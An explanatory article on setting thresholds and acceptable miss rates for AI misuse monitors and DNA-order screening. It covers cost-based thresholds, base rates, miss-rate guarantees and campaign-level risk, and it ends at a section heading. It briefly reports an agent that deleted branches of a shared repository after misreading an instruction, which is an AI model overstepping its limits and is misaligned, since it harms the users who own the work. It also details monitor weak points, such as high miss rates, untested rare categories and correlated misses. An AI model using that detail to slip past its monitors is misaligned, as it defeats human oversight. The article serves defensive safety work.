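# Setting acceptable miss rates for AI misuse monitors by how severe the harm can be

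## What is a miss rate, and what does a monitor's threshold decide?

A misuse monitor is an automated system that scores requests, outputs or orders for signs of dangerous use. AI companies run such monitors on their models' traffic, and companies that make custom DNA run them on customers' orders. Every misuse monitor lets some dangerous activity through and stops some harmless activity. Its operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, usually by changing the threshold, which is the score at or above which the monitor acts.

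The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor fails to flag. The miss rate a company should accept depends partly on how good the monitor is, since a weak one leaves only bad choices. It also depends on the harm a miss could do, which ranges from a few seconds wasted on a spam message to a great many deaths if someone gets help with a biological weapon.

### Where monitors work

The most familiar setting is the traffic between users and an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains classifiers (smaller AI systems that sort text into categories) to detect when a user asks Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with biology, or when the model produces a harmful answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that sets off a classifier goes instead to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, an arrangement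 called a fallback. The sorting is hard because much of biology is dual use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Screening of DNA synthesis orders is an older example of monitoring for misuse. Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and a service that supplies vaccine researchers could also supply someone trying to assemble a virus. Experts first recommended screening all orders in 2006, and members of an industry consortium now voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). Companies that screen compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and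 send any match above a set threshold for further review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* adds that companies also check who is ordering, from what institution, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

Monitors also watch what AI agents do. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using other software, and here the monitor scores the model's own actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of those requests, which led the company to suspect that many were approving by reflex. A classifier now handles approvals by default for most subscribers. Often nobody in this setting intends harm. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*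 describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. The monitor's error rates are calculated the same way whether or not anyone intends harm.

### From a case to an action

A case is whatever unit the monitor scores, such as one exchange with a chatbot, one DNA order or one command. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides a monitor for AI agents into parts that fit the other settings reasonably well. The designer first chooses what the monitor sees, such as the latest message alone or the whole conversation so far, and how often it runs, such as after every message or only after the agent has acted. A scoring function then assigns a number to how suspicious the visible material is.

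The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to produce that number. A company can ask a general-purpose language model a question such as "does this text contain harmful content?", train a dedicated classifier that outputs a probability, or use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a language model rates suspicion from 1 to 10 several times, and the score is the average of those ratings. In DNA screening, the score measures how similar the ordered DNA is to a known sequence of concern.

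A monitor applies its threshold last, after giving the case a suspicion score. It flags the case if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise lets it pass. The threshold sets how much suspicion is enough for a flag, but adds no information about the case beyond what is already in the score.

A flag can lead to different actions. The system may block or alter the answer, end the session or send the case to a human reviewer, and in severe cases the company may go to the police. In Claude Code, a blocked command comes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. So it matters what an evaluation counts as a flag. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, counts a case as flagged only when the service recommends some action on it,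 such as review by a moderator, and not when it just makes a silent entry in a log.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Each case is either dangerous or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose that a model handles 10 million exchanges a day and that 100 of them are dangerous. Its monitor flags 99% of the dangerous exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A day then looks like this:

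| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 (caught) | 1 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 (false alarms) | about 9,989,900 (rightly passed) | 9,999,900 |

The standard measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

- **Recall** is the share of truly dangerous cases that the monitor flags: 99 out of 100, or 99%.
- **Miss rate**, also called the false negative rate, is one minus recall: 1%.
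- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: about 10,000 out of 9,999,900, or 0.1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous: 99 out of about 10,099, or roughly 1%.
- **Base rate** is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, before any monitoring: 1 in 100,000.

So a monitor that sounds excellent, with 99% recall and one false alarm per thousand harmless exchanges, raises alarms that are wrong 99 times out of 100. The reason is the base rate. Harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1, and a tiny fraction of an enormous number is still large. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

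precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is very small too.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examined this problem in computer security. It considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which stem from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Recall affects precision much less. At the lower false positive rate, a drop in recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Lowering the false positive rate is therefore the more effective way to make alarms believable, but it does not reduce the number of dangerous exchanges a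 monitor misses.

Test results can hide all this, because a benchmark needs many dangerous examples to be useful. In one part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, half the cases are harmful, and the example's monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on such a set. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a 10% rate would be impractical for the example's company because it would mean a million false alarms a day. *SITO* instead recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, the example's monitor would have a precision of 91%, but that base rate is a thousand times the one in the example.

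Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is misleading here because a company that chose by it would switch its monitor off. The example's monitor errs on about 10,001 exchanges, which makes it about 99.9% accurate. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate, because it errs only on the 100 dangerous exchanges.

A monitor can also be poor at catching misuse even when a case it passes is almost certainly harmless. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes DNA screening as a "rule-out" test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order poses no risk. But where dangerous orders are very rare, nearly every order would deserve that confidence without screening. The miss rate shows whether the test rules anything out.

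### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is above the highest possible score, the monitor flags nothing, so recall and the false positive rate are both zero. As the threshold is lowered, the monitor flags more cases of both misuse and harmless use, and neither rate can fall. Both reach 100% when the monitor flags everything. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random scores would give a straight diagonal line. A perfect monitor's curve would run straight up the left-hand edge, reaching 100% recall with no false positives.

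Here are three points on an invented curve for the example's monitor, if it scored exchanges from 1 to 10:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 catches nine more dangerous exchanges a day, with 1,000 additional false alarms for each one. Lowering it from 8 to 7 catches roughly one more a day, with 100,000 additional false alarms. Real curves are less regular but usually bend this way, so catching the last few dangerous cases adds the most false alarms per case. The area under the curve, a common one-number summary, can therefore be misleading. It averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but with a base rate like this one, a company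 can handle only the very lowest of those rates.

Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code shows this trade-off in practice. The first stage is a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reasons about each flagged action. With both stages running, the false positive rate falls to 0.4%, but the miss rate rises to 17%. The second stage cannot lower the miss rate because it sees only flagged actions and can only remove flags.

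Those two miss rates are much less certain than the false positive rates beside them. Ordinary traffic is plentiful and nearly all harmless, so Anthropic could measure false positives on 10,000 real actions, but it had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses. The 17% miss rate represents nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Nobody can count a working monitor's misses directly, because nobody has found them. Estimates have to come from collections of known dangerous cases, and Pramod and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real safety, since real adversaries can devise attacks that a benchmark doesn't include.

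Changing the threshold moves a company along its monitor's existing curve, and only a better monitor can give the same recall with fewer false alarms. Anthropic moved along the curve when it set the classifiers on Fable 5 to fire on many requests it knew were likely to be benign, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to pass. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, which it can widen to be more confident of catching harmful requests. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. It checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use requests, which suggests that the monitor improved. But it published no miss rate for either version, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier rather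 than a more permissive boundary.

### Same score, different harm

A ROC curve doesn't show which of its points is best. To choose one, a company has to judge how bad each kind of error would be, and it can't get that from the suspicion score alone. The score typically expresses how likely a case is to be dangerous, not how harmful the result would be. When Anthropic reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions, it had a model grade the severity of harm on a separate scale from 0 to 10, where an overwritten scratch file is a 0, deleted rows in a live database are a 7, and a leak of a company's entire source code is a 10.

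A company can set a different threshold for each classifier it uses. For example, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, and Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out.

Suppose a company's monitors give two messages the same suspicion score, 8 out of 10. One is the thousandth similar message that a fraud ring has drafted with the model's help. The other asks for help with what may be a step towards a pathogen. Should the same threshold apply to both?

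## How does the best threshold follow from the costs of the two errors?

That depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a company judges that a request has probability *p* of being dangerous. Flagging it is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper whenever *p* × C_FN exceeds (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to

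*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) derived a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which also includes costs for correct decisions. The version here assumes those costs are zero. The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which flagging and passing have the same average cost.

If a false alarm and a miss each cost a dollar, the break-even probability of misuse is 50%. If a miss costs 1,000 dollars and a false alarm still costs one, the break-even probability drops to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the company should flag a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. If a miss costs 10 million dollars, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10 million. Elkan gives a more familiar case, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the company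 only needs to know how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.

The costs must all be measured from the same baseline, though they don't have to be in money. Elkan's example of getting this wrong is a set of German loan data that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. A bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two refusals should have the same cost. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it counts the value of an answer twice, once as a cost of blocking it by mistake and again as a benefit of letting it through.

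Many safety classifiers use a threshold that wasn't derived from the costs of errors. The usual default is 0.5, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025). That threshold is right only if the scores are true probabilities and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Two of the three classifiers in the paper's threshold test had their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1. But F1 doesn't account for the costs of the two errors, so 0.1 isn't necessarily the right threshold either.

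### The matching point on the ROC curve

To choose one threshold for all its traffic, a company needs the average cost per case. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, this is

*b*(1 − *r*) × C_FN + (1 − *b*)*f* × C_FP.

Lowering the threshold a little raises recall by a small amount, d*r*, and the false positive rate by another, d*f*. The change saves *b* × C_FN × d*r* in misses and adds (1 − *b*) × C_FP × d*f* in false alarms. It is worth making until the saving no longer exceeds the addition, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

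d*r*/d*f* = ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (C_FP/C_FN).

The curve is steepest at its left end, where the monitor flags very little and misses many dangerous examples. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett take a case where harmless examples outnumber dangerous ones by 5 to 1. If the two errors cost the same, the best slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best slope is 1/5, which lies much further right on the curve.

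Here is the invented monitor from the previous section again, with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a cost of one dollar per false alarm:

| Threshold | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Daily cost if a miss costs $1,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| 9 | 10 | 1,000 | $11,000 | $100 million |
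| 8 | 1 | 10,000 | $11,000 | $10 million |
| 7 | 0.1 | 100,000 | $100,100 | $1.1 million |
| Flag everything | 0 | 10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

At 1,000 dollars a miss, thresholds 9 and 8 tie, so any miss rate from 1% to 10% is acceptable. At 10 million dollars a miss, the company should lower the threshold to 7 or below, where the miss rate is at most 0.1%. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and concludes that a system is badly built if its operators cannot adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

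### Worse harm that is also rarer

The slope at the best point on the curve depends on the base rate as well as the severity of the harm. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is an attempt at fraud, that missing one costs 1,000 dollars, and that each false alarm costs 1 dollar. The best slope is then about 100. It is also about 100 for a harm that is a thousand times worse and a thousand times rarer, with 1 attempt in 100 million requests and a cost of 1 million dollars per miss. If the monitor is equally good at spotting both, the company should accept the same miss rate for both.

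This is consistent with the break-even rule. The break-even probability for the worse harm is a thousand times lower, but when dangerous requests are also a thousand times rarer, the same suspicious wording implies a probability of danger about a thousand times lower, so the two changes cancel out. How the company should treat the fraud message and the pathogen message that both scored 8 therefore depends on what the score measures. If it were a true probability, the company should flag pathogen messages at a much lower score than fraud messages. If it measures only how much a message resembles known misuse, the company also has to consider how common each kind of misuse is.

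Expected cost therefore supports a stricter threshold for catastrophic misuse only if its greater severity more than makes up for its rarity. This is plausible, because a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, perhaps a billion times as much as a typical fraud, and it is hard to believe that serious attempts to start one are a billion times rarer. But most such attempts would fail with or without a model's help, which lowers the expected cost of a miss.

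### Does catastrophe need a rule of its own?

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, holds that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and on courts, which accept many false negatives because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. All of this already follows from the break-even rule. To justify more caution than the rule implies, a company would need a reason why expected cost understates the problem.

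Risk aversion could be one. Expected cost treats a certain loss of a thousand lives as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million, and many people would find the gamble worse. Suppose society weighs a loss by its square, so that a harm a thousand times larger counts a million times as much. In the example above, the best slope for the rarer harm then falls from 100 to 0.1, and the company should accept far fewer misses. But the right degree of risk aversion can't be derived from the theory, and it changes the threshold enormously.

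Irreversibility is a firmer reason for caution. A company that sets its fraud threshold too high will hear from victims and banks, and can lower it. If it sets its threshold for pandemic pathogens too high, it may have no clear evidence of the mistake until a pandemic starts. If it sets that threshold too low, users will complain about blocked requests, and it can raise it. Because the company can correct overblocking but can't undo a pandemic, it makes sense to start with a pathogen threshold below its best estimate and raise it as evidence comes in.

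Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, arguing that cost-benefit analysis fails for "ruin", a loss from which a whole system cannot recover. They point out that taking a small risk of ruin often enough makes ruin nearly certain. At 1 in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures. They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs every finite benefit.

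The point about repetition is correct, but it doesn't require a new rule, because a company can add up expected costs over all its cases (the next section deals with repeated attempts). Infinite cost is harder to use because it makes the break-even probability zero and removes any reason to prefer a monitor that misses 1 attack in a million to one that misses 1 in 10, since both would have the same infinite expected cost. Taleb and colleagues would say that nobody should run such a risk. They confine the argument to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, and leave localised harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. By that test, most attacks don't count as ruin, including some that would kill thousands. The test is also open to dispute, because they count genetically modified organisms as a ruin risk but not nuclear energy.

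The most useful argument is that people know very little about very rare events. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Correcting an estimate this close to zero almost always raises it. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

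A company that relaxes a threshold because some kind of attack is a thousand times rarer is relying on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Testing can't easily confirm such an estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials without a harmful result it takes to shift the odds a hundredfold toward a model's harm rate being half of a suspected rate, rather than the suspected rate itself. It takes 915 trials if the suspected rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur writes about testing models, but the same arithmetic applies to estimates of how rarely users attempt something.

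### Would extreme stakes justify blocking everything?

If a miss could cost a trillion dollars, the break-even probability is one in a trillion, and almost every question about biology is riskier than that. Following the rule would then mean blocking everything, which amounts to not offering the model. Writers on existential risk call this "Pascal's mugging", in which anyone who describes a large enough harm can dictate the decision, however unlikely the harm is. Price answers that decision makers have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from fanciful ones, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for deciding whether to take AI risk seriously at all, but it doesn't help with a single request, whose chance of leading to an attack is tiny.

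The cost of a miss should be calculated as the damage multiplied by the model's uplift, which is how much its answer raises the chance of that damage. If an attack would do a trillion dollars of damage and the answer raises its chance of success by 1 in 100,000, the miss costs 10 million dollars. If any textbook has the same information, the miss costs almost nothing. Uplift is difficult to estimate, though. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommend studies of how much a model helps people, but consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model.

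The company should also count the benefits lost when it blocks legitimate requests. Provost and Fawcett include unrealised benefits in the cost of an error, and in biology these can be large, because some blocked requests come from people working on vaccines or outbreak detection. If a false alarm can slightly raise the chance of a pandemic, or make one worse, then both kinds of error carry extreme stakes, and C_FN no longer outweighs everything else. This reply can be abused in the same way as the objection, since anyone can imagine a blocked request that would have prevented a catastrophe.

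The table above suggests another reply, which is that blocking everything is a poor choice even at high stakes if the monitor is good. At 10 million dollars a miss, the break-even probability is 1 in 10 million, and the average exchange in the example is a hundred times more likely than that to be dangerous. An exchange therefore has to look safer than average to pass, much as Anthropic required of biology requests when it first set Fable 5's classifiers. Even so, 99% of harmless exchanges pass at threshold 7, and the daily cost is about a ninth of the cost of blocking everything. Blocking everything becomes cheaper than using threshold 7 only when a miss costs more than about 99 million dollars. The objection is much stronger when the monitor is weak.

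A company can also cap the false positive rate at, say, 1% and accept whatever misses remain. This keeps the model usable but doesn't answer the objection, because the remaining risk may still be intolerable. If it is, the company shouldn't offer the model, and the cap only makes that harder to see.

### When scores are not probabilities

The break-even rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 1% of the cases that score 1% are dangerous, and likewise at every other level. Monitors' scores are often miscalibrated because of how developers train them. If half the training examples are dangerous, the scores are suited to traffic in which half of all requests are dangerous. Elkan gives a correction for a changed base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a score of 99% from such a monitor means a true probability of only about 0.1%. The right threshold on these scores is therefore about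 99% for a 1,000-dollar miss and about 1% for a 10-million-dollar miss. The correction works only if the training examples resemble real requests in every respect except how common the dangerous ones are.

The problem gets worse for probabilities near zero. A score from 1 to 10 is far too coarse to separate a probability of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100,000. Such a score is also hard to check, because a company would have to label tens of millions of cases to find a handful of dangerous ones. But errors in this range matter when a miss would be very harmful. Suppose a monitor rates a request at 1 in 100 million when the true figure is 1 in a million. If the break-even probability is 1 in 10 million, the company will wrongly let the request through, whereas the same error wouldn't affect the decision if the break-even probability were 50%.

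*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the rule to network intrusion alerts. It assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. In the paper's simulation, calibrated scores with this threshold led to far lower losses than uncalibrated scores with a threshold of 70%, which let many more attacks through. But the comparison changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it doesn't show how much calibration contributed. The 9% threshold is also far higher than 1 in 10 million.

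Elkan describes a common type of classifier whose scores are too close to 0 or 1 to use as probabilities but tend to rank cases correctly. For these classifiers, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by trying different values on real data. This avoids the need for calibration, but the company still has to know what it wants the threshold to achieve.

### Fixing one error rate and minimising the other

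A company that cannot put a number on the harm from a miss can cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Provost and Fawcett describe a version in which the company caps the false positive rate and picks the monitor and threshold with the highest recall under that cap. The company can also cap the miss rate and minimize the false positive rate.

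Any such limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the company in the example caps false positives at 0.1%, it ends up at threshold 8. That is better than threshold 9 only if a miss does more harm than 1,000 false alarms, and better than threshold 7 only if it does less harm than 100,000. If that range looks implausible for the harm in question, the cap is wrong.

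Reviewers' time can also limit how many flags a company can handle. If reviewers can handle 1,000 flags a day, the company in the example has to use threshold 9 and accept ten misses a day, whether a miss means spam or something far worse. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, the threshold has to rise. If several monitors share reviewers, the company should divide the reviewers' time so that the last case they review from each monitor prevents the same expected harm, *p* × C_FN. Otherwise frequent, minor flags will take up time needed for rare, serious ones.

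Even a cap on false alarms can be hard to keep. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set probe thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%. Being 95% confident that a threshold meets the 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and the 10% limit requires at least 29. One of Gao's four tests had only 23, too few to set a threshold for either limit. Another had 100, but the thresholds meant for 10% produced false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of new cases. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds. In the same test, a probe with a high area under the ROC curve (0.92) caught none of the 38 dangerous cases at the 5% setting.

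For catastrophic harm a company would rather have a guarantee about misses. In July 2026 Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, showed how to get one from any monitor that produces a score. They run the monitor on examples already known to be unsafe and choose the most permissive threshold at which

(number missed + 1) / (number of examples + 1)

is no higher than the target miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the monitor will miss the next case. To guarantee a miss rate of 1%, a company needs at least 99 unsafe examples and a monitor that catches them all. For 0.1% it needs 999. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the company might have drawn, and a stricter version, which holds with a chosen level of confidence, generally needs more.

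Those numbers are a serious obstacle for the worst harms. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions for testing its Claude Code monitor. Even if the monitor had caught all 52, the lowest miss rate Anthropic could have guaranteed this way is 1.9%. *Removable Defects* starts from the costs of errors and reaches a similar conclusion, that the number of labelled fatal examples needed to certify a near-zero miss rate grows in proportion to the stakes. Companies can write artificial examples, but the guarantee assumes that future unsafe cases come from the same population as the test examples, which is false when an attacker tries something new.

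Schirmer and colleagues tested the miss-rate guarantee only on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer. The miss rate stayed at its target for both monitored models, but low targets brought high false alarm rates. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for an older model that solved 26%. That is discouraging for misuse monitoring, where far more than 90% of cases are harmless. On conversations with harmful content, they fixed the false alarm rate instead. A general-purpose safety classifier then caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in one dataset, while a classifier trained for the other dataset caught nearly all of the harmful conversations in that dataset.

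The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across all kinds of unsafe cases. If the most dangerous kind makes up less than 1% of those cases, a monitor could miss every instance of it and still meet a 1% target.

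## What changes when harm comes from many small acts or from one catastrophic act?

A company can set a separate acceptable miss rate for each kind of misuse, with higher rates for some kinds than for others. Fraud and spam do cumulative harm through many acts that each cause limited damage. A company that misses a tenth of them still prevents most of the harm, and it can often find the offenders later. Even one successful biological attack is intolerable, because it could do catastrophic harm that finding the attacker afterwards would not undo.

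### Harm that adds up

For cumulative harm, the damage that gets past a monitor is

remaining harm = number of acts × harm per act × miss rate.

Suppose users attempt 10,000 frauds with a model's help, and each would cost its victim $500. A monitor with 90% recall would miss 1,000 frauds, which would do $500,000 of damage, while one with 99% recall would miss 100, which would do $50,000. The estimate of harm per act should include only the harm that the model's help adds.

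Each percentage point of recall prevents 50,000 dollars of damage here, but may cost more than that in false alarms. For the hypothetical monitor from the earlier sections, going from 90% to 99% recall adds 1,000 false alarms for each extra fraud caught. If a false alarm costs one dollar, the company would pay 1,000 dollars to prevent a 500-dollar fraud, so under the expected-cost rule it should stay at 90%.

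The total of many small losses is also predictable, so the company can budget for it. If misses are independent, a monitor with a 10% miss rate will almost always miss between 900 and 1,100 of 10,000 frauds.

### Catching repeat offenders

People who commit fraud tend to do it more than once, which gives even a weak monitor several chances to flag them. If the monitor has 50% recall per act, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5¹⁰) of never being flagged.

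How much harm a monitor prevents depends on what the company does after a flag. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt ten frauds. If a monitor with 50% recall only blocks the acts it flags, 5,000 of the 10,000 frauds succeed. If the company also bans each account at its first flag, the average fraudster completes one fraud, and about 1,000 succeed. Without bans, the monitor would need 90% recall to get the same result.

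Later review can work almost as well as real-time blocking. If the company blocks nothing and bans each account only after its first flagged fraud has gone through, about 2,000 frauds succeed instead of 10,000. A slower review gives each account more time to do harm before it is banned.

Random sampling works for the same reason. If reviewers read a random 5% of conversations, a scheme that takes 100 conversations has a 99.4% chance of appearing in the sample, even if the monitor flags none of them, while a scheme that takes one conversation has a 5% chance. The company can also use the sample to estimate the monitor's miss rate, provided the misuse is common enough to turn up.

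These conclusions are weaker if the monitor's misses are correlated. A fraudster who sends nearly identical messages may get every one of them past the monitor for the same reason. With perfect correlation, a fraudster who acts ten times is no more likely to be caught than one who acts once, so a monitor with a 50% miss rate would miss half of the fraudsters entirely.

False alarms accumulate as well. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so a company that bans people at the first flag will lose many of its heaviest users. It can wait for more flags before banning anyone. At 50% recall, someone who attempts ten frauds has a 95% chance of being flagged at least three times, while a harmless user has about a 1 in 8 million chance of being flagged three times in ten messages. But false alarms are correlated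 too, and a fraud investigator who pastes in scam letters all day will be flagged repeatedly.

Companies usually need some steps between a flag and a ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that first suspends an account for repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

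A banned fraudster can also open a new account. If the monitor has 50% recall and accounts are banned at the first flag, a fraudster completes one 500-dollar fraud per account on average, so fraud is still profitable if a new account costs less than 500 dollars to set up. At 90% recall, the average falls to about 56 dollars per account. Identity checks that make new accounts more expensive can therefore partly compensate for lower recall.

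### When one success is too many

For catastrophic harm, a company can start from the risk it is willing to tolerate and work backwards. Let *N* be the number of serious campaigns a year that use the model, where a campaign is one person's or group's whole attempt. Let *s* be the chance that a campaign succeeds if nobody detects it, and *m* the share of campaigns that the monitor misses. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *N* × *m* × *s*. If the company tolerates at most *T* a year, then

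*m* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *s*).

In a hypothetical case, attackers run 10 campaigns a year, each with a 10% chance of success if there is no monitor. That would produce an average of one successful attack a year. If the tolerance is 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years on average, the monitor has to prevent 999 of every 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed, so the tolerable miss rate is 0.1%.

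Engineers who design chemical plants make much the same calculation, using a method called layer of protection analysis. Chambers explains that they work out how much risk reduction a plant needs to meet a target accident frequency, then convert it into an allowed probability that a safety system fails when needed. Aviation regulators also allow less risk for worse failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), since replaced, calls for an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a European standard for vertical take-off aircraft allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 for minor failures and 1 in a billion for catastrophic ones in its strictest category.

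These industries have two advantages over an AI company. Valve failures aren't deliberate attempts to exploit weaknesses in the safety system, and engineers have long records of how often valves fail. Even so, *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a conference paper by the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), claims only that the method gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, and only if analysts follow its rules.

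An estimate for AI misuse will be much rougher. If the true values of *N* and *s* are both ten times lower than in the example, the tolerable miss rate is 10%. If both are ten times higher, it is 0.001%. The formula can still show whether a company's choices are consistent. A company that accepts a 5% miss rate and tolerates 0.001 attacks a year is assuming that, without a monitor, its model would contribute to no more than one successful attack in 50 years. Outside experts can debate that assumption more easily than a threshold.

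The tolerance also has to cover all routes to the same disaster combined. If five AI companies each allow themselves 0.001 attacks a year, the public faces 0.005 attacks a year. Chambers describes a similar problem in plant safety, where several events can set off the same accident.

As with fraud, only uplift should count, so *s* should be the amount by which the model raises a campaign's chance of success. In their uplift model, Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage from a success, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI assistant. They concentrate on novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

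Clymer and colleagues model safeguards as a delay rather than using a miss rate. A red team (people paid to try to get past the safeguards) records how long it takes to get each harmful request answered, and the model adds that time to a novice's project. If the safeguards add months, many novices will give up before they succeed. This is arguably more realistic than a fixed miss rate, because a patient attacker will get more requests answered than a careless one. But the model needs an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that its parameters are highly uncertain.

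A company can't rely on experience to correct these estimates. Suppose its monitor misses 10% of campaigns, a hundred times the tolerable rate of 0.1%. With the figures above, the company should expect one successful attack every ten years, so it has about a 60% chance of seeing none in its first five years.

### Stopping a campaign in time

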